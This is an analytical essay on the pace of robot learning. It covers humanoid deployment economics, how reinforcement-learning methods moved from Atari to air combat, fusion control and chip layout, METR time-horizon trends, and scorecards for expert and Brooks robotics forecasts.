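GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has acknowledged that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. GXO is still extending its work with Agility to two more warehouses in early 2027. The expansion is reasonable evidence that GXO expects the robots to improve, but Kelleher's statement is better evidence of what they are worth today.

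Safety slows deployment too. An engineer can make a fixed arm safe by cutting its power, whereas a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. Agility is designing Digit 5 to work more safely in spaces it shares with people, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Until a site's owner accepts that the robot is safe around people, it has to work apart from them.

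Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year servicing each robot and assumes each will last five years. In 2025 it reduced the book value of its equipment, mostly deployed robots, by $2.8 million. Agility didn't explain why in the filing, but Sankar suspects that older robots were going out of use early. If so, each robot costs more per year than Agility planned, and customers have a good reason to wait for the next model.

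### Why deployment can run ahead of ability

Entertaining people is easier for a robot than working in a warehouse. A robot performer can repeat the same movements on a stage its owner has prepared, and it hardly needs to handle objects, the task at which learned policies remain least reliable. If it falls, it may spoil the show, but it won't stop a production line. Thousands of entertainment robots can therefore go into use before humanoids can do much factory work.

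Makers and laboratories also buy humanoids to record demonstrations for training the next model, and a robot can be worth its price to them even if it fails most tasks. Fortune (2026) describes massive state support for Chinese startups, and Fang attributes about 30% of Chinese demand to government and private programmes. China's authorities want to be able to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026.

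Some of the resulting trials produce useful measurements. Nexithon Technologies reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time for handling a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. The eight-hour run averaged 12.6 seconds per task, so the robot must have worked almost without a break. That is strong evidence about one task on one day, but a factory would also need to know how the robot performs after six months.

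Demand that depends on investors and public money can disappear even while the robots improve. Investment in the Chinese humanoid sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., which cites the business magazine Caixin. If shipments fall in 2027, the cause may be a lack of funding rather than worse robots. The rise in 2026 also came partly from funding that didn't depend on the robots doing useful work.

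## Which methods carried over from games to robots

In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that people were using "the same techniques" as DeepMind's 2013 game research to build very different systems. According to the official record, the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he said these systems could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and "even design the components of next-generation semiconductors". Clark's own published text has "layout" instead of "components", which is more accurate because the best-known system of this kind arranges components that engineers have already designed.

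Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a technique. In all three examples, a neural network learns by trial and error to collect more reward, as DQN did. But DQN also learned from pixels, estimated the value of each action and replayed old experience. The later systems kept only some of these methods.

| System | Algorithm | Values for actions | Replay memory | Input | Where it ran |
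|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat, winner | PPO | No | No | Exact flight data | Simulator |
| Air combat, runner-up | SAC | Yes | Yes | Exact flight data | Simulator |
| Plasma control | MPO | Yes | Yes | Magnetic sensors | Simulator, then a research reactor |
| Chip layout | PPO | No | No | List of parts and connections | Design software |

### Air combat

The air-combat result comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that the American military research agency DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams developed agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one dogfights. In August 2020 the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*).

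The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, had more in common with DQN than the winner did. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, trained it with SAC, which, like DQN, estimates the value of actions and learns from a replay memory. They also used prioritised replay and n-step returns, two of the improvements in the Atari agent Rainbow. One policy chose which of three other separately trained policies flew the plane.

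The task gave little reward to learn from. An agent did damage only when its target was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone in front of its nose. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An agent flying at random would almost never line up such a shot, so Pope and colleagues added rewards based on their knowledge of air combat.

Heron also started with SAC, but its results stopped improving. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the team traced the problem to the algorithm and switched to PPO. The agent that beat the pilot was therefore trained with a method that uses neither DQN's replay memory nor its action values. Darcey put the training at 31 years of flight time. The interviewer mentioned four billion steps, and Darcey thought each lasted a tenth of a second. Those steps would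 add up to only about 13 years, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Both agents received exact information about the opponent's position, which a real pilot doesn't have. Heron's agent won largely through head-on gun attacks that Darcey said a human wouldn't make. The match also had only one pilot and five fights. Clark specified "simulations", and the result supports that part of the claim, but it is weak evidence about real combat.

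AI had already flown a real fighter by the time of the speech. In December 2022, several teams' agents controlled a modified F-16 against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, an AI-controlled F-16 flew dogfights against one with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such tests in the air. According to Breaking Defense, officials refused to give the win-loss record, so people outside the programme can't compare it with the 5–0 result.

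More recent tests have addressed some of the simulation's shortcuts. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 interceptions over eight flights in which the agents used data from an infrared sensor. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot on board who could switch back to human control. DARPA's announcements don't identify the training algorithms, so these flights are evidence that AI can fly a fighter, but not that DQN's methods made it possible.

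### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat, but some useful shapes are unstable and need constant correction. Engineers normally combine several controllers, which they have to redesign or retune for each new shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced most of a tokamak's usual control system with one network. It reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained it on 5,000 copies of a simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. They varied the plasma's properties and modelled the sensors' noise and delays, much as other researchers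 had done for robots. They then ran the network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, without further training.

In the main test, the network positioned the edge of the plasma with a typical error of 0.75 centimetres, against a goal of 2. It also held two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that conventional methods could probably have done this too, with much more work.

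The tokamak controller is Clark's best example. Its algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), uses a critic that estimates the value of actions and learns from a replay memory. It also uses DQN's discount of 0.99 per step, although 100 steps last 10 milliseconds in the tokamak and almost seven seconds in an Atari game. Martin Riedmiller co-wrote both the DQN paper and the tokamak paper.

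"Stabilize the plasma in fusion reactors" still overstates what the experiment showed. TCV is a research machine that doesn't generate electricity, and a conventional controller formed each plasma before the learned one took over. DeepMind's follow-up, *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2024), listed lower accuracy and long training among the method's drawbacks. It reduced both, though the improvement of up to 65% in shape accuracy was in simulation.

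Other laboratories have since taken up the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies it to an American tokamak, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work for the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) presents a neural-network alternative to RL that also shaped plasmas precisely on TCV.

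### Chip layout and the dispute over it

In June 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a chip-layout method in *Nature*. Their agent places a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the small parts. The reward comes only at the end and is higher for layouts with shorter wires and less congestion. The team trained the agent with PPO and reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

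The dispute is over whether RL works better than older methods. In March 2023, four months before Clark's speech, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a test of Google's method. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that improves a layout through random changes, often did better. The Google team objected that Kahng's group had used much less computing power and had not first trained the agent on other chips, which was central to the method.

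*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023. A year later, after an investigation, it published an addendum with more detail about the method and did not retract the paper. Google's continued use of the method is good evidence that it produces workable layouts, but outsiders can't tell from that whether another method would have produced better ones in the same time. Clark's statement depends only on the weaker claim that AI can lay out chips. The chip-layout work is a weak example of inheritance from DQN, because its agent did not use pixels, action values or a replay memory.

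### The same training code for Dota 2 and a robot hand

Clark gave a better example of continuity in 2019, when he was OpenAI's policy director. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he discussed two systems that OpenAI had trained with PPO, using the same code. One played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, and beat the reigning world champions that April. The other was the robot hand that turned a block.

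Clark argued that the two problems are similar for a computer. A hand has 20 or 30 joints, and a Dota 2 player has 10 to 20 main actions. Neither agent has complete information, because much of the game's map is hidden and the hand can't directly sense the whole shape of an object. The numbers are only loosely comparable, since a Dota 2 player also has to choose where to aim each action. But the shared code is strong evidence that one method could learn both a game and a physical skill, given a fast simulator and a reward.

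The robot hand also needed domain randomisation to work outside the simulator, and a separate vision network to work with ordinary cameras. It and the game-playing system both used PPO, a method from 2017. That is a close link between games and robots, but the link between either system and DQN is much weaker.

### Which system inherited what

The table compares DQN with four later systems. "Pretraining" means developers first trained the network on text and images from the web. Waymo hasn't published the full design of its cars' software, so "research" marks methods its researchers have described in papers.

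| Ingredient | DQN, 2013 | OpenAI's hand, 2018 | ANYmal on stairs, 2021 | π0.5, 2025 | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from pixels | Yes | In a separate network | No | Yes | Yes, plus laser and radar |
| Q-learning | Yes | No | No | No | Research |
| Replay memory | Yes | No | No | No | Research |
| Policy gradients | No | Yes | Yes | No | Research |
| Simulation at scale | No, one emulator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
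| Demonstrations | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internet pretraining | No | No | No | Yes | Research |
| Transformers | No | No | No | Yes | Research |

The hand and the walking robot used nearly the same methods, and PPO and fast simulation contributed more to both than DQN did. π0.5, a vision-language-action model, has only learning from pixels in common with DQN.

Models like π0.5 are the best evidence that robot learning did not develop from Atari work alone. They combine internet pretraining with imitation of human operators, and neither needs a reward. They also use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating between languages. Imitation learning was in use long before DQN. Around 1991, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer a van from camera images by observing a human driver.

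Google's QT-Opt, which Clark didn't mention, brought DQN's method to real robots. It applied Q-learning to camera images and is much closer to DQN than the hand or ANYmal are.

Most robot developers later turned to demonstrations, but some have added RL back as a second stage, as Physical Intelligence did with π\*0.6. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo's researchers similarly combined human driving data with SAC, which cut failures in the hardest test scenarios by more than 38%. The history therefore looks more like several lines of research merging than one method spreading from games.

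### Why the methods spread and changed

Shared software made it easy to take a method from one field to another. The Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a common set of Atari games. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, which gave many kinds of task the same simple interface for actions, observations and rewards, so researchers could try the same learning code on an Atari game and a simulated body with few changes.

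The organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials connected an open-source flight simulator to the teams' agents through an interface modelled on Gym. DeMay and colleagues say that much of the necessary software already existed, and they cite Atari as evidence that RL can outperform people. After four months, the leading teams' agents flew recognisable fighter manoeuvres. Heron, the winner, had worked on Atari, Doom and StarCraft 2 before the competition, according to HotHardware's *DARPA's AlphaDogfight Aerial Competition Results In Flawless AI Victory*. So air combat gained tools and experienced people from games, even though the winning agent didn't use DQN.

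Unlike the Atari games, many of the standard tasks with simulated bodies required a paid licence for most of the 2010s, because they ran on the physics engine MuJoCo. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it free, then released its source code in May 2022. This let other developers inspect and change the engine, which helped make later projects such as Newton possible.

In July 2021, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said the company could make enormous progress where it had plenty of data, and that robotics didn't have enough. This was a reasonable choice for a company that had released the language model GPT-3 a year earlier. The shortage of data also shows why success with the hand didn't lead straight to useful robots. A simulator could supply practice at turning a cube, but for household work OpenAI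 had no source of data comparable to the text on the web.

Internet pretraining later supplied part of the data that robotics lacked. OpenAI invested in the robot makers 1X and Figure, and in 2024 it began hiring for its own new robotics team. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on augmented-reality glasses at Meta, joined that November to run robotics and consumer hardware.

By then OpenAI had many more competitors. NVIDIA, which sells graphics processors, had begun giving away robot simulators, and in March 2025 it released GR00T N1, a robot model with downloadable weights. These tools help its main business because people who train robots with them usually need NVIDIA's chips. Researchers also left large laboratories to start companies. Sergey Levine, who had led Google's early grasping experiments, co-founded Physical Intelligence in 2024, and it raised $400 million that November.

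Air combat followed a similar path from research to business. In July 2021 the defence company Shield AI bought Heron Systems (Selinger, *Artificial intelligence firms Shield AI, Heron Systems join forces*). Seventeen months later, agents from Shield AI and three other organisations flew the real F-16.

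## How to measure the pace and check forecasts against it

A rate of progress requires the same quantity measured at two or more dates. If the quantity rises from x₁ to x₂ over a time Δt, and grows by a steady percentage, its doubling time is

T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(x₂/x₁)

The arithmetic is easy, and most errors come from the numbers people put into it. A sound estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose one quantity and measure it the same way at every date.
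2. Include failures, not just the attempts somebody chose to publish.
3. Fit a rate to all the dates.
4. Repeat the fit from several start dates.
5. Only then extrapolate, and give the range that the different fits produce.

A list of famous milestones, such as Space Invaders in 2013, a robot hand turning a block in 2018, and chores in unfamiliar homes in 2026, breaks all five rules. The results are counted in points, turns and completed chores, so they share no common quantity. The list leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and the 44% of home trials that Figure's robots failed. It has no series of numbers to fit a trend to. It starts in 2013 because DQN became famous, but starting with the van that learned to steer from camera images around 1991 would make the period almost three times as long. Extrapolating from the list would only be guessing which result will make the news next.

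Even a consistent test can give two different rates of progress. Google DeepMind compared two versions of its on-device robot model, released 13 months apart, on the same low-cost arm. With the most training data, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3%. That eightfold increase equals a doubling about every 4.3 months, but the failure rate only halved over the full 13 months. Both rates are correct, but the failure rate is more useful for a robot that already works most of the time, because a success rate above 50% can't double.

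### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which has no upper limit. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

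Software professionals attempted most of the tasks, which gave each task a human time, t. Each AI model then made about eight attempts per task, and the team fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

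A typical β is about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 65% on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. The predicted rate reaches 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes, which fits the team's finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, though METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

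To estimate the growth rate, the team plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

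The human times also come from people new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### Software compared with driving

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to other kinds of task. It found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, contest mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

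For driving, METR instead used the average distance between disengagements, because a drive has no natural length and nobody publishes success rates for ten-minute and two-hour drives. A disengagement is when a driver takes over from the system. The distances came from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, with equal miles on each.

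If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is one half when t = k ln 2, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 times the average gap. For example, if a car averages 100 miles between disengagements, and 50 of those are city miles that take 100 minutes and 50 are highway miles that take 50 minutes, the average gap is 150 minutes and the horizon is about 104 minutes.

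The factor of ln 2 and the assumed speeds change the horizon but not the doubling time, because they multiply every point on the trend by the same amount. The doubling time depends on the reported distances, which are less reliable because drivers choose where to use the system. If they avoid difficult roads, the horizon looks too long, and if they use it on harder roads as the software improves, progress looks too slow. Tesla's trend may also be a poor guide to driverless cars in general. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but found that Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

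Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or a factor of 2⁶ = 64. A 20-month doubling time gives 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3. A one-hour horizon would therefore grow to 64 hours at the first rate and to about two hours and 20 minutes at the second.

Slow progress at one car company doesn't establish slow progress for robots in general. Driving was the only real-world physical task in the comparison. METR also collected results from RLBench, a test for simulated robot arms, but listed task-level data from it as future work.

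### The software trend in 2026

METR expanded its tests to 228 tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three start dates. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at each doubling rate from the new tests.

| Start of trend | Original tasks | Expanded tasks | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13 times |
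| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 300 times |

The 2019 row for the expanded tasks uses old estimates for the earliest models. The two-year forecast varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on the start date, so a forecast that gives only one doubling time leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The latest estimate is close to the fast end. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years, to about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At the pace since 2019, it would reach about 355 hours, or two months of work.

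The doubling time is better established than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those completion times, however, could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which the available data couldn't rule out.

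Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

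Real work may also be harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurement and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of performance in an office.

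Software also has an advantage over most physical work, because a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. In METR's November tests, models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

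### A possible horizon for home robots

No published trend for home robots is comparable to METR's for software, but one company has released figures that could start one. In autumn 2026, Sunday Robotics put its Memo robot in 20 homes where it had not worked before, chosen from a waiting list. Over several weeks, the robots carried out 121 laundry-folding jobs with 1,860 items and needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*.

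The average intervention lasted less than three minutes. If interventions took up 0.2% of the time, there was on average at least one for every 25 hours of folding (3 minutes ÷ 0.002). If they averaged 30 seconds, there was one about every four hours. The time between interventions is a similar measure to the distance between Tesla's disengagements, and Sunday could measure it again each year.

This measure has only one data point so far, so it can't show a rate of progress. It also leaves out badly folded clothes that nobody stepped in to fix. A useful series would repeat the measurement with the same kinds of homes and clothing, and count bad folds as failures.

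### How the expert surveys did

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gives the median number of years until each had a 50% chance of being feasible. Three of the milestones concern Atari games or physical skills:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Result by December 2026 |
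|---|---|---|
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | Early 2025 | Met on the standard 57 games in March 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not shown at that speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Not shown |

The researchers were about five years too pessimistic on Atari, if the 57 games count as "all". On laundry they were probably at least four years too optimistic. Sunday's robots fold reliably, but the criterion also requires the speed of a shop employee. In its published video, Figure's robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, or over 75 seconds per towel.

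Robots had still become much better at folding laundry. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels but took about 25 minutes per towel, a rate of 2.4 an hour. At five minutes for four towels and an estimated 89% success per towel, Figure's robot would fold about 43 correctly in an hour. That is an 18-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every four years. The comparison breaks the first rule because the older robot worked in a laboratory and the newer one in unfamiliar homes, so the true improvement is probably larger.

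The LEGO milestone needs many precise steps in a row. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 89.6% of its precise insertions in July 2026. If a robot placed each brick with that success rate and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish a 100-brick set about once in 60,000 attempts.

Strictly, none of these results proves the laundry or LEGO forecasts wrong. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to try, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that a milestone is infeasible. A forecast is easier to score if it names a public test.

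A median also hides how much forecasters disagree. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints the answers of two participants in the 2016 survey. One gave AI a 30% chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years, and the other gave it 90%.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. But when Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents when every occupation could be fully automated, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year difference must come largely from how the questions were worded. These forecasts can't be scored yet, and they are better evidence about researchers' opinions than about the pace of robotics.

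### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, he judged several of the remaining ones early.

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Result |
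|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 | Correct: none by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly correct: Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Probably correct: no reliable demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |
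| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of a major US city | 2032 | Wrong on a plain reading |

Brooks leaves the last prediction, for 2032, open. Waymo's cars carry passengers between ordinary addresses without a driver, but Brooks points out that remote staff can advise them and gig workers close doors left open. The prediction was wrong by years if "driverless" means no person in the car, but it has not yet been proved wrong if the word means no human help at all. For the 50-city prediction, Brooks accepts cars with remote help, which makes that prediction harder to get right. The same definition would make the 2032 prediction wrong.

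Brooks's record is good, especially compared with what company executives were promising in 2018, but giving only an earliest date makes a prediction easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2029 or 2090. Some of Brooks's predictions also had a latest date, which made them riskier. For example, Brooks predicted that the next big idea in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and counts large language models as that idea.

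The newest robot prediction is harder to score. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects that usable robot dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that it may improve markedly. Without a definition of "pathetic", people could still disagree in 2036 about whether he was right. A better version would specify tasks, such as buttoning an unfamiliar shirt, and how fast a robot must do them compared with a person.

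Like pessimistic forecasts about robots, forecasts about software can be hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a software horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after one model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) raised the guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast. It doesn't settle which forecast was better, though, because it comes from a new set of tasks, and Cotra had warned that the old set could no longer measure such long horizons.

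### Is physical skill inherently harder?

People who expect robots to keep lagging behind software often cite Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning only recently. Physical skills feel easy to us because the hard work happens unconsciously.

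METR's comparison fits this, since Tesla's self-driving improved several times more slowly than AI did on software tasks. But how long ago a physical skill evolved doesn't predict very well how early machines learn it. Recognising faces and spoken words is an ancient ability too, and neural networks became good at both well before contest mathematics. Robots also managed athletic feats before housework. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry the real test.

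A better explanation is that AI systems have had more practice available for some tasks than for others. The web provided images and speech, and simulators provided practice at walking, but neither provides much experience with cloth. If this explanation is right, the paradox comes from a shortage of practice that developers can fix. If the paradox has a deeper cause, robots will lag even where practice is plentiful and success is easy to score. If performance on a physical task improved as fast as software under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against the evolutionary explanation.

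### How large is the data gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute without a break, that is about 12.6 trillion words. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of its own robot data, or a little over one year. On this measure, the language model's training data is almost 90,000 times as large as that robot data.

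The estimate is useful for scale, but an hour of reading and an hour of robot work aren't equivalent. A robot that folds clothes doesn't need experience of every human activity, and it can start from a network already trained on web data. π0.5 could at least partly tidy unfamiliar homes after training in only about 100 others.

Video of people is another source of training data. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to pay people a billion dollars in a year to film themselves doing chores. By Figure's count, its data on human behaviour raised success in the home trials from 9% to 56%, but the trials didn't test how far such data can replace robot data.

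Goldberg proposes getting around the data gap with conventional engineering. Hand-written software for planning and grasping could make robots useful enough to put to work, and that work would produce data. The size of the gap would matter much less if a general robot policy trained on, say, a million hours of robot data, about a thousandth of Goldberg's total, could complete 95% of new chores in unfamiliar homes. If success levelled off well below 95% despite much larger data sets, lack of data would not be the only problem.

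### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, Brooks noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot training relies on cameras and joint positions. The essay also describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. In the January scorecard, Brooks argued that today's training methods ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, and that no current robot can control force well enough to help an elderly person out of bed.

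But existing robots are strong evidence that some manipulation tasks can be done without touch. Operators of the ALOHA arms couldn't feel what the grippers touched, but their demonstrations were good enough to teach a policy to put a battery in a remote control. OpenAI's hand turned a block without using its touch sensors. The person with numb fingers also eventually lit the match. For tasks like these, touch seems to affect speed and reliability more than whether the task is possible.

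Lifting a person is different because the robot must limit its force on a body whose weight can shift suddenly. Finding a key in a pocket is also different because a camera is of little use there. To test Brooks's claim, researchers could train the same policy on these tasks with and without touch, using equal amounts of data. If the version without touch matched a person's speed and success rate, Brooks would be wrong. If touch produced a large improvement, collecting more camera video would be a poor way to close the gap.

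### Will working robots supply the missing data?

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence argues that robots can supply the data themselves. Once they are useful enough for customers to buy, each hour of work also produces an hour of data, which improves the next model and makes more robots worth buying. He also argues that substitutes such as human video and simulation have limits, because developers eventually need data from the robot itself.

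Whether this closes Goldberg's gap depends mostly on how fast the number of working robots grows. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. A fleet of 2,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 220 years to collect that much. The fleet would reach the total in its eighth year if it doubled every year, or in its fifth if it quadrupled every year. Humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but customers bought most of those robots for purposes other than housework.

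Hours of robot work are also less useful as training data when they repeat the same task. Digit moved 100,000 totes in one warehouse, but another robot would learn very little about handling shirts from recordings of that work. To collect more useful data, companies would need to deploy robots in varied places and record their failures as well as their successes.

Tesla is the closest thing to a test of Levine's idea. Its customers had driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving by 2025, far more experience than any household robot has, yet METR still estimated one doubling every 20 months. A large fleet evidently doesn't guarantee progress as fast as software's. The evidence isn't decisive, because Tesla may have used its data poorly and driving has unusually high safety requirements. On a smaller scale, π\*0.6 roughly halved its failure rate on its hardest tasks after practice on the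 robot.

If Levine's argument is right, robots will get better at handling homes and tasks outside their deployment data as the fleet grows. If a company's fleet grew tenfold and its failure rate on a fixed set of unfamiliar chores hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Most companies that could run this test don't yet have fleets doing varied household work.
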